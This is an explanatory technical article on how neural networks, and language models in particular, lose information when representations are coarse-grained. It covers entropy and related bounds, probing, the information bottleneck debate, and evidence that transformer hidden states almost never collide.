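# Information loss when AI systems coarse-grain internal representations and outputs

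## What is lost when a representation is made coarser?

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one in which several distinct states become the same state. For example, a census table might put everyone aged 30 to 39 in one row. AI systems coarse-grain when they average many vectors into one, round numbers to save memory, or turn a probability distribution into a single answer. Researchers who study these systems do it too when they summarize thousands of numbers in a readable phrase. Any of these steps may lose information. How much they lose, and whether the loss matters, depends on what someone later wants to find out and what tools they have.

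### Layers, activations and outputs

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which do arithmetic in a long series of stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using constants called weights, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The weights are learned from training examples. The list a layer computes for a given input is a vector called the layer's activation, or representation, of that input. In a large language model, this vector typically has thousands of entries, and every layer computes one for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes.

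The last formula in the chain makes the numbers positive and scales them so they add up to one. The result is the output distribution, a probability for each answer the network could give. For one photograph, an image classifier might produce 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 spread over everything else. A language model produces a probability for every token that might come next.

A coarse-graining, put formally, is a many-to-one map. It sends each fine state to one coarse state, and it sends at least two fine states to the same place. Two inputs that end up with the same description collide. A map with no collisions is injective, and anyone who knows such a map can in principle run it backwards. Four forms of coarse-graining recur in AI systems:

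| Form | Operation | Two states that become one |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Combine several activations into one, usually by an average or a maximum | 1 and 3 average to 2; so do 2 and 2 |
| Quantising | Round to the nearest permitted value | 0.31 and 0.34 both become 0.3 |
| Categorising | Replace graded numbers with a label | Cat at 0.70 and cat at 0.51 both become "cat" |
| Keeping some parts | Retain chosen entries and drop the rest | (5, 1) and (5, 9) both become 5 |

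The last column lists possible collisions. Merging two states loses no information if only one of them ever occurs, so a measure of loss has to account for how often each state occurs.

### Counting the loss in bits

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by the uncertainty it removes. Suppose a system receives a picture of a cat, a dog, a car or a truck, each equally likely. Two yes-or-no questions always settle which one it is ("Is it alive?", then "Is it a cat?" or "Is it a car?"), and no other scheme of questions does better on average. The picture therefore carries 2 bits. In general the entropy of a variable X, its average uncertainty, is

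H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(x) is the probability of each. With four values at probability ¼, every term is ¼ × 2, and the total is 2.

If the system keeps only a label Y, either "animal" or "vehicle", someone who sees the label still faces two equally likely pictures, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. This is the information lost, the conditional entropy H(X|Y). The label keeps the other 1 of the original 2 bits, which is the mutual information between picture and label, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

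That figure is correct but not very informative to a user, because how much the label loses depends on the question the user wants answered. The answer to "Is it alive?" has 1 bit of entropy, and the label supplies all of it. For someone who already knows that the picture shows an animal, the answer to "Cat or dog?" also has 1 bit of entropy, but the label supplies none of it.

*A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) defines the loss of a many-to-one map as the entropy of the fine description minus the entropy of the coarse one, and shows that this difference equals the conditional entropy of the fine state given the coarse state. It also proves that, for finite sets of states, this is the only measure of loss, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. The losses from successive stages must add up. When a weighted coin decides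 which of two processes to run, the loss must be the weighted average of their losses. A slight change in the process must change the loss only slightly. In the example, going from the picture to "animal or vehicle" loses 1 bit and going from that label to no label loses another, which add up to the picture's 2 bits.

The same paper uses a small example to show that the information lost by merging two states depends on how often each occurs. Merging two equally likely states loses one bit. Merging a state that always occurs with one that never does loses nothing, because there is still no doubt about which state it was. If cats and cars each make up 49% of the pictures, and dogs and trucks 1% each, labeling each picture "animal" or "vehicle" loses only about 0.14 bits on average. But nobody can pick out a dog from the label alone, so the average loss in bits is a poor guide for a user who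 cares mostly about rare cases.

*Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* (2013) proves that the information loss is infinite whenever the input varies continuously and some output value has positive probability. For example, keeping only the sign of a real number discards infinitely many digits. Computers store activations at finite precision, so the loss there is finite, but it can still be large. A vector of 4,096 entries at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, while a label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10. Much of the vector's capacity may be unused or filled with unwanted detail. It is usually more useful to measure the information lost about a stated target, which can never exceed the target's entropy (at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no property), though even this is hard to compute for a real network.

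### What later processing cannot restore

Let T be the target, X the fine description and Y whatever a system computes from X. The data processing inequality is I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;X), which means that Y cannot contain more information about T than X does.

To prove this, we can count the information that X and Y together give about T in two orders. If we count X first, we get I(T;X), and Y adds nothing because it depends on T only through X. If we count Y first, we get I(T;Y), and X adds an amount that cannot be negative. Both orders give the same total, so I(T;X) is at least as large as I(T;Y). The difference is the information about T that the fine description X would still give someone who already had the coarse description Y.

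The inequality assumes that Y comes from X and from nothing else that bears on T. A language model that describes an activation after also reading the original text can include facts that the activation never held. Adding random noise does not break the assumption, because noise unrelated to T carries no information about it.

When the two sides of the inequality are equal, the coarse description is *sufficient* for the target T. It may leave out a lot of detail, but it keeps all the information the original had about T. For example, if someone tosses a bent coin 100 times and records only the number of heads, 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences are reduced to 101 possible counts. The count is still as good as the full sequence for estimating the coin's bias, provided the tosses are independent and the bias is constant. If someone may have swapped the coin halfway through, the order of the tosses matters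 and the count is no longer sufficient. Whether a description is sufficient therefore depends on the target and the assumptions as well as on the description itself.

Where a description falls short of sufficiency, Fano's inequality turns the missing bits into a minimum rate of mistakes. In the version that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give for M equally likely possibilities, measured in bits, it reads

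P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M,

where I is the information that the guess carries about the truth. By the data processing inequality this is at most what the description carries, so the bound holds for every method of guessing. The term log₂ M is the uncertainty at the start, and to make errors rare the information has to come close to it. Take 1,024 equally likely inputs, which is 10 bits, and a description that keeps 4. Any guesser must then be wrong at least half the time.

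The bound gives a minimum error rate, and the true rate is often much higher. If those 4 bits sort the inputs into 16 equal groups of 64, the best guess is wrong 98% of the time. For the four pictures and the label "animal or vehicle", the formula gives a minimum of zero and a sharper version of the inequality gives about 19%, while the true rate is 50%. The share of information lost can also differ from the error rate. A channel that flips one binary digit in a hundred, when zeros and ones are equally common, loses about 8% of the information rather than 1%, because nothing in the output shows which digits are wrong.

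Users can often tolerate some error, and Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the fewest bits they then need. The user chooses a distortion measure, which assigns a number to each kind of mistake according to how bad it is, and a maximum average distortion D. The minimum number of bits is the smallest mutual information between the original and the approximation that keeps average distortion at or below D. For a record of fair coin flips, perfect recovery takes 1 bit per flip. Accepting 11% wrong flips reduces this to half a bit, although a real code gets close to that limit only by encoding long sequences of flips together.

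The measured distortion depends on how much weight each kind of error is given. The 1-bit label for the four pictures has no distortion if confusing a cat with a dog or a car with a truck counts for nothing, but high distortion if every confusion counts equally. Engineers usually choose squared error, the squared distance between the original numbers and the approximation, which is convenient. But an approximation can have low squared error and still miss a small component needed to answer someone's question.

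### Three senses of "lost"

The quantities so far assume an observer with unlimited computing power. When people say that a network has "lost" some information, they often mean something else, and it helps to distinguish three meanings.

Information is *erased* when the coarse state no longer depends on it. Once the four pictures have been labelled "animal" or "vehicle", no decoder (any procedure that guesses a fact from a representation) can tell cat from dog using the label alone. That distinction can be recovered only from the finer description, if someone kept it. Information can also be partly erased, and Fano's inequality then limits how accurate the best decoder can be.

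A representation can also contain information that a given decoder cannot extract. Encryption is the standard example. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) point out that intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal those plans, but an analyst who cannot break the cipher learns nothing. They therefore define information relative to a permitted family of decoders, V. Usable information, or V-information, is how much the family's best average prediction of the target improves, in bits, when the decoders can see the representation. If the family includes every possible decoder, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

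Suppose a layer encodes each of the four pictures as two numbers: cat as (0, 0), dog as (1, 1), car as (0, 1) and truck as (1, 0). Each picture has a different code, so the layer has lost no information about which picture it received. The picture shows something alive exactly when the two numbers match. Now suppose the decoder can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers and convert it into a probability. No straight line separates the matching pairs from the others, and the decoder does best by assigning a probability of 50% to every picture. The layer therefore has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer to "Is it alive?" but 0 bits of information that this decoder can use.

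Suppose the next layer checks whether the numbers match and outputs 1 or 0. Its output no longer distinguishes cat from dog or car from truck, but the same simple decoder can now use it to answer "Is it alive?" without error. The coarser representation therefore has more usable information about this question.

Xu and colleagues describe such gains in usable information as a violation of the data processing inequality. Shannon's theorem still holds, because usable information is a different quantity from mutual information, which never rose. The extra layer did some of the computation that the decoder could not do. This is also why people train networks to compute features from raw pixels, even though the features can never have more mutual information with an image's label than the pixels do. Processing can also make information less usable. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible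 to invert, so even an injective map can produce an output from which no practical decoder can recover the input. A proof that a network's representations are injective therefore rules out erasure but does not establish how hard the input is to recover.

Whether information is out of reach therefore depends on both the representation and the decoder, and a stronger decoder may recover what a weaker one cannot. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes usable information as a generalisation of Shannon's measure that is relative to the observer. It adds that the score for a single input can be negative if the decoder would have predicted better by ignoring that input, but the average over the data the decoder was fitted to cannot be negative.

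Finally, a representation can contain information that the model doesn't use. For example, a layer might have one number for "alive or not" and another for "cat or dog", followed by layers that multiply the second number by zero. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a property off the activations, could distinguish cats from dogs perfectly, even though the network's answers would be the same for either animal. A successful probe shows that the information is present and that this kind of decoder can extract it. To learn whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing only the second number and checking whether the output changes.

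Whether a distinction is ignored or erased can depend on which part of the system one examines. In that last network, the difference between cat and dog is present but ignored at the early layer, and erased in the final answer. An auditor with access to the activations and a customer who sees only the output can therefore both be right when they disagree about whether the system has lost the difference.

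## How is information loss measured in a neural network?

The information a layer loses can be measured as the entropy of the network's input X minus the mutual information between X and the layer's activation A. For most networks, this value doesn't depend on what the network learned, although researchers argued between 2017 and 2021 over curves that seemed to show that it did. Alternative measures specify who is reading the activation and for what purpose.

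### Mutual information in a deterministic network

Once training stops, the weights of a typical network stay fixed, and the same input always produces the same activation. Someone who knows the input is in no doubt about the activation, so H(A|X) is zero and

I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X) = H(A).

The mutual information therefore depends only on which distinct activations occur and how often, not on how far apart they are or whether a later layer could distinguish them.

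If the input varies continuously, the amount of information a layer keeps about it is usually infinite. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (Alomrani, 2021) states that this holds when every activation function, the non-linear function a layer applies to its weighted sums, has a smoothly changing slope that is positive everywhere. The S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid both qualify. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, but it never gives two numbers the same output, so in principle all of the input's infinitely many digits survive. Another common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it does merge inputs. A single ReLU unit with a continuous input keeps infinitely many bits about the positive inputs and loses infinitely many about the negative ones, so it is hard to express the loss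 as a useful number.

In practice, researchers work with a finite data set. If it holds n distinct, equally likely inputs, H(X) is log₂ n, and I(X;A) is also log₂ n if no two inputs share an activation. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) that with strictly increasing activation functions, no two inputs share an activation except for a set of weights with probability zero. This is true even when deeper layers have fewer neurons, since a single real number can take a different value for every input. I(X;A) is therefore log₂ n at every layer of such a network, whether its weights are random, half-trained or fully trained.

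### Loss that comes from binning

To get a measure that varies, researchers have often sorted each neuron's activations into bins and computed the mutual information between the input and the bins. Suppose 1,000 equally likely inputs give one neuron 1,000 distinct activations between −1 and 1. Bins fine enough to separate all the activations give log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, the true value. Ten bins give at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the measurement leaves out at least 6.64 bits that are still present in the network.

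With the number of bins held at ten, the result also depends on where the activations lie:

| Position of the 1,000 distinct activations | Ten equal bins | Bins that separate every value |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from −1 to 1 | 3.32 bits | 9.97 bits |
| 500 very close to −1 and 500 very close to 1 | 1 bit | 9.97 bits |
| All very close to 1 | 0 bits | 9.97 bits |

If a neuron's activations start out evenly spaced and drift to the two ends of their range during training, the neuron seems to lose 2.32 bits, even though each input still produces a different activation.

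The 3.32-bit ceiling applies to a single neuron. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) explain in *Information Bottleneck* that a layer of d neurons with m bins each has m^d possible combinations, so its ceiling is d log₂ m bits. Three neurons with ten bins each have 1,000 combinations, enough to separate every input in the example. Wide layers can therefore appear to lose no information even when the binning is very crude. Goldfeld and colleagues sorted the output of each neuron in an image classifier into two bins, and the information estimate for 10,000 images of handwritten digits was still close to its maximum at every layer and every stage of training.

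### The information bottleneck dispute

The best-known use of binned estimates was to test a theory about why neural networks work. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to choose a good coarse description. With T for the target, as before, it asks for the description A that has the least information about the input while keeping at least a chosen amount of information about T. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give the usual way of solving it, which is to minimise

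I(X;A) − β I(T;A),

where a larger β puts more weight on predicting the target. The solution approximates a minimal sufficient description, which is the coarsest one that is still sufficient for the target. The label "animal or vehicle" is one for the question "Is it alive?"

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training finds such descriptions without being designed to. They trained small tanh networks, with up to seven hidden layers that narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, to answer a yes-or-no question about patterns of 12 binary digits. Only 4,096 such patterns exist, so they could use the full distribution in their calculations. They sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and repeated the training from 50 random starting points. At each stage of training, they plotted each layer's information about the input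 against its information about the correct answer.

The plots showed two phases, which Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called fitting and compression. During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the answer. Then, over thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. They also believed compression was largely responsible for the networks' ability to generalize, or do well on examples outside the training set. However, when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the answer, which they compared to overfitting.

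In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues concluded that none of these claims holds in general. They ran the original code and reproduced both phases with tanh. With ReLU and 100 bins across the range of activity, information about the input only rose. They then trained larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used a different estimator. The tanh network again compressed, but the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which used sigmoid neurons.

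A model of a single neuron shows why binned information can fall during training with tanh but not with ReLU. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies the activation function. With tanh and 30 bins, a weight of 0.01 leaves practically every activation in the two bins nearest zero, which gives 1 bit. A weight of 1 spreads the activations over all the bins and gives about 4.9 bits. A weight of 100 pushes nearly all of them into the two end bins, and the figure drops to about 1.15 bits. As weights grow during training, the binned information therefore rises and then falls, while the true mutual information is infinite throughout. With ReLU, positive activations have no upper limit, so the binned information keeps rising.

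In their other experiments, networks compressed about as much when each training step used the whole data set, which removes the randomness of small batches, the supposed cause of compression. Compression was also neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, its supposed effect. But when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part during fitting, not in a later phase, even while their total information about the input increased. Measuring only the total would have missed this loss.

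The argument was partly about how to estimate mutual information. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the conference's public review that their critics had estimated it incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe's group tried two other estimators and still found no compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which used bins that adapt to the activations, reports compression in some ReLU networks but not others, and no distinct phases in the average of 50. It also reports compression with several other activation functions that, unlike tanh, do not flatten out at both ends. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh.

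When Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins for the original 2017 network, the mutual information curves flattened towards 12 bits, the full entropy of the 4,096 inputs. To make the mutual information meaningful, they built networks that add random noise to every neuron's output. Activations closer together than the noise become hard to tell apart, so the network can actually lose information. Small amounts of noise barely changed the networks' behavior. On MNIST, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 made about 50 errors on the validation images, the same as one without noise.

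In a noisy version of the 2017 network, the mutual information rose and later fell, when activations of inputs from the same class began to form tight clusters. Constraining the weights to keep most neurons away from the flat ends of tanh removed both the clusters and the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it, and only the unconstrained network's test loss rose late in training. The binned measure closely followed the clustering in these networks. The 2017 curves therefore recorded a real change in the geometry of the activations, but in a network without noise, that change was not a loss of information in Shannon's sense.

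Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose neurons could each take at most 256 values (8 bits), which made the mutual information finite and let them compute it exactly instead of estimating it. This differs from binning because the next layer receives the rounded values, so the network, as well as the researcher, loses whatever the rounding removes. They used the 2017 task and averaged over 50 repetitions. The output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the other hidden layers stayed almost constant. No hidden ReLU layer showed a compression phase.

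The result for ReLU was different on MNIST. A network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases in its ReLU layers, but it reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their exact mutual information stayed at its maximum in all but the last layer. The group also repeated the older binning method on the 2017 task. With 30 bins, the ReLU network's estimated information about the answer rose at some point from one layer to the next, which must be an error because the data processing inequality rules out such a rise.

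Later reviews accept that mutual information with the input is uninformative in an ordinary deterministic network, and that a compression phase is not universal. Whether researchers see one depends on the activation function, the width of the layers and the estimator. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) cites work that found both phases in a large image network using an estimator without bins, and a review that found that the choice of estimator has a profound effect. The claim that compression explains generalization has less support. Alomrani notes that some networks are invertible by design, so they cannot compress in this sense, yet they still perform well on standard benchmarks. The separate hypothesis that clustering helps generalization may still prove correct.

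### Usable information

Usable information avoids the problem because it depends on what the permitted family of decoders, V, can read from the activation. In the formula that Xu and colleagues give, f[A](T) is the probability that a decoder f assigns to the true value of the target after seeing the activation A. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the lowest average surprise that any of its members can achieve,

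H_V(T|A) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[A](T)],

where "inf" means the lowest value the family can reach or approach, and E is the average over cases. H_V(T) is the same quantity when the decoder sees no activation. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(A→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|A).

For a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally common, the best a decoder can do without the activation is assign each answer 50% probability, so H_V(T) is 1 bit. If the best permitted decoder with the activation assigns 90% probability to the true answer in every case, the remaining uncertainty is log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits. The definition requires that decoders in V be able to ignore the activation, so the usable information is never negative.

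The average can hide individual failures. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* also scores each case as the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability the decoder gives the truth with the activation divided by the probability it gives without it. A case where the activation raises the probability from 50% to 90% scores +0.85 bits, and one where it lowers the probability from 50% to 10% scores −2.32 bits. A researcher can use these scores to find the inputs that a coarse description represents poorly.

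The formula also shows why a layer's computation can increase usable information. If the layer applies a function g before the decoder f reads the activation, the observer is in effect using a single decoder that combines g and f, and this decoder may lie outside V. Shannon's measure already allows every such combination, so g cannot increase it.

It is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for a family of limited complexity, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Popular estimators of Shannon information do much worse with large vectors. One cannot return more than the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, so a batch of 256 can never show more than 8 bits. Another has a variance that grows at least exponentially with the amount of information being measured.

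One can measure the loss from a coarse-graining step by computing the usable information before and after it with the same decoder family V. Usable information can also increase, as it did in the layer that checked whether two numbers matched. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what a representation adds beyond some other variable for a given family of decoders. If that variable is the coarse description, the conditional version measures what those decoders would gain from also having the original activation.

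### Weak and strong probes

Researchers disagree about how to choose the family V. In practice, they train a probe, which is one member of V, and treat its performance as evidence about the layer. But a probe's accuracy depends on its own capacity (how complicated a function it can learn) as well as the information in the activation. Spiridonov and colleagues describe two opposing remedies.

Supporters of weak probes want to be able to attribute a probe's success to the layer it reads. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. The data processing inequality rules out the layers adding information about the class, so the linear probes must have been detecting a change in the form of that information. A powerful probe could have made that change itself, so its success would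 be little evidence of which layer had made it.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information in a representation. When the answer depends on whether two numbers match, as in the earlier example, a linear probe detects 0 bits, while a probe with one small hidden layer can detect the full 1 bit.

But making probes stronger eventually brings back the original difficulty. If no two inputs share an activation, an unlimited probe does equally well on every layer, on the raw input and on an untrained network. Its performance depends only on how predictable the target is from the data, so it reveals nothing about the layer. Even linear probes are not always weak. With 4,096 entries per activation and only 1,000 training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of yes-or-no labels, even random ones, so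 only its performance on new examples is informative.

The right probe capacity depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out whether an attacker could recover private data from stored activations, the researcher should use the strongest probe an attacker could train. A probe much more powerful than the next layer will overestimate what that layer can extract in one step.

Researchers can also test how much the choice of decoder affects the results. Spiridonov and colleagues, whose probes rebuild small patches of a layer's input from its output, compared a linear decoder with three wider ones. They had hoped that the widest decoder would do practically no better than the next widest in at least 80% of 60 test cases, but this was true in only 63%. Where a layer narrowed its input, wider decoders tended to recover more, so the published scores are lower bounds. Comparisons were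 more stable than scores. In 18 of 20 cases, the linear and widest decoders agreed on whether trained weights preserved more than random weights did. They also trained the decoders on shuffled targets to see how well a decoder could score when the layer's output carried no information about the target.

### Fraction of variance explained

Interpretability researchers often have no particular question in mind when they simplify an activation. Instead they try to rebuild the whole vector from the simplified version and score the result by

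fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖A − Â‖² / E‖A − Ā‖².

Here Â is the reconstruction, Ā is the average activation, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

This score also assumes an observer. Xu and colleagues show that it is a special case of usable information, in which each decoder predicts the original activation with a bell curve of fixed width, centered on a linear function of the decoder's input. With the width they choose, the decoder's log loss, in natural-log units, is the squared distance between its prediction and the truth, plus a constant. The lowest average loss is the total variance plus that constant without the coarse description, and the squared error plus the same constant with it. The difference is the variance minus the error, which equals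 the fraction of variance explained times the total variance. The score therefore suits someone who cares only about squared distance.

The fraction of variance that a reconstruction explains may have little to do with whether it keeps the information the network uses. Suppose an activation has two independent entries, with variances 99 and 1, and the network answers "yes" exactly when the low-variance entry is above its average. A reconstruction that copies the high-variance entry and replaces the other with its average has a mean squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, so it explains 0.99 of the variance. But the network gives the same answer for every input when it runs on this reconstruction, and no decoder could do better than chance, because the reconstruction contains no information about the original answer. A reconstruction that keeps only the low-variance entry explains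 0.01 of the variance, and the network gets every answer right.

The score also depends on units. A researcher can divide the high-variance entry by its standard deviation and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, which leaves the network's computation unchanged. Both entries then have variance 1, and the reconstruction that scored 0.99 now scores 0.5. Mutual information does not change under such rescaling, and it gives small components more weight than the score does. For example, if both entries are normally distributed and measured with noise of variance 0.1, the measurements carry about 5.0 bits about the high-variance entry and 1.7 bits about the other, so the low-variance entry accounts for about a quarter of the information despite having 1% of the variance.

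The two measures can also disagree in models based on a real network. Spiridonov and colleagues built simplified models of four layers of an image classifier, in which they could calculate both measures exactly at several noise levels. They compared the trained filters with random ones, and in 6 of 16 comparisons the filters that allowed the better reconstruction carried less information about the input. In a separate test on tiny black-and-white image patches, they compared encoders trained for a task with random encoders. The encoder that kept more information gave the better reconstruction in only 68% of pairs with a linear decoder, compared with 90% with the best possible decoder.

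A high fraction of variance explained is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction has kept the information the network uses. A more direct test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much of the network's performance remains. The "loss recovered" score for sparse autoencoders is based on this idea. In the two-entry example, this test would reveal the failure because the network would give the same answer to every input.

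## How much of the input survives inside a network?

A network's layers may map different inputs to the same activation before anyone averages, rounds or summarizes it. Researchers have proved that, under idealized conditions, this almost never happens in the most common kind of language model. Image networks seem to lose much more of the input, but researchers have measured them differently.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

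Most large language models are decoder-only transformers. A token's activation is often called its hidden state. The model moves information between tokens through attention, which takes weighted averages of vectors from different positions. In a decoder-only model, these averages cover only the current and earlier tokens, so only the last token's state can depend on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from that state.

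*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts have probability zero of producing the same internal representation, even though averaging and several other operations in a transformer are many-to-one. A layer can easily merge two arbitrary vectors, but the proof concerns only vectors that come from actual prompts, and there are finitely many of those when the vocabulary is fixed and prompts have a maximum length.

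The proof takes two different prompts and defines D(θ) as the squared distance between their last-token states when the model has weights θ. The prompts collide exactly when D(θ) = 0. Attention, normalization and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic, meaning that near any point a convergent power series gives their exact value. Combinations of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, so D is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume. For example, w² − 1 is zero only at 1 and −1, and a weight drawn at random from a bell curve has zero probability of being exactly either. The proof needs smooth functions because a function like ReLU is zero for every negative number without being zero everywhere, so a random draw can easily make it zero.

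One set of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to show that D is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can make the last state equal to that token's embedding (its initial vector) plus a vector for its position. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can put almost all its weight on the first position where they differ and copy that token's information to the end. For each pair of prompts, the weights that fail to separate them therefore form a set with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs, so these sets together also have zero volume, and random weights separate all the prompts at once with probability one.

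Training changes the weights, so the proof must also rule out collisions caused by training. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map on the weights and is locally reversible outside a set of measure zero. A step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but cannot reduce its volume to zero. A collision therefore has probability zero after any finite number of steps. This holds for step sizes between 0 and 1, whether each step uses a small random batch or the full data set.

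von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the output distribution. Some common training practices fall outside the proof, including clipping and low-precision updates. It is also possible to build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

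### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last.

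In a harder test, they added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose states were closest together, then compared the results. By their count, this made more than 343 billion pairs per model. Neither GPT-2 Small nor Gemma3-1B produced a collision.

Collisions must therefore be very rare among ordinary texts. But 100,000 prompts are a tiny sample, and neither search targeted the prompts most likely to collide. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) had already described some of these. The paper compares a prompt with a copy whose last token is repeated once. If information about position fades with distance, the two prompts' last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompt gets longer. In exact arithmetic they can remain distinct, which is all the injectivity proof requires. At 16 bits or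 fewer, they can become identical, and the model must then respond to both prompts in the same way.

Barbero and colleagues also asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero. The model began to answer "one" when the string was only about 300 digits long. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 improved the answers considerably, so this kind of mistake doesn't prove that two states have merged.

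### What finite precision changes

The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited digits. At finite precision, some collisions are unavoidable. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries of 16 bits, so it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token in a sequence contributes up to log₂ 128,256 = 16.97 bits. Dividing 65,536 by 16.97 gives about 3,860 tokens, less than a thirtieth of the longest prompt the model accepts. Beyond that length, there are more possible sequences than states, so at least two sequences must share a state.

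Most of these sequences are gibberish that nobody would type. If ordinary text carried 4 bits per token, for instance, typical texts would outnumber the states only beyond about 16,400 tokens. But the count also assumes the network can produce every possible pattern of bits. A real network probably uses only a small fraction of them, so collisions may start at shorter lengths.

The counting argument applies only to a single state. With the states at every position, each new token adds another 65,536 bits of capacity but takes at most 17 bits to specify. Counting alone therefore doesn't imply that any two prompts must share the same states, however long they are.

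Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, make a similar count for whole prompts. Suppose that a model cannot distinguish values closer together than ε, and that its vectors have d entries and stay within a radius r. It can then distinguish at most

(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts of m vectors. A model that always picks its most probable next token gives one output per distinguishable prompt, so this is also a limit on how many different texts it can produce. For any given prompt length, there are therefore longer texts that no prompt can make the model write. The longest texts that remain possible grow only in proportion to the prompt. In tests on several models, this limit was within a factor of ten of what they could actually do.

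### How close the states come to colliding

Two states can be distinct but so close that a little noise would make them indistinguishable. von Strauss uses two measures of this. The first is the separation margin, the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a set:

m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖,

where F(s) is the last-token state for prompt s. As long as every state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. A larger disturbance could bring the closest pair together at their midpoint.

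The second is the co-Lipschitz constant, the smallest distance between states per token changed:

α = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / (number of positions where s and s′ differ).

A small α means that some prompts differ in many tokens but have similar states. In practice, von Strauss replaces each minimum with the lowest 1% of sampled values, so a single outlier cannot determine the result. Dividing by the average length of the state vectors then makes layers comparable, because these vectors get longer with depth.

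von Strauss applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at full precision, though some did after rounding the states to 4 bits. As prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, the rescaled margin in the last layer stayed roughly the same, while the co-Lipschitz constant tended to fall, especially in larger models. von Strauss interprets the fall as a sign that long prompts come closer to being indistinguishable in practice.

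Part of this fall may be arithmetic. The prompts in each pair are random texts of equal length, so they usually differ at most positions. Even if the distance between their states stayed the same, the ratio would drop about 32-fold as the length rose from 16 to 512 tokens. The result therefore doesn't establish that changing one token has less effect in a long prompt. Testing that would require comparing long prompts that differ by a single token, as Barbero and colleagues do in their proof.

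### Recovering the prompt

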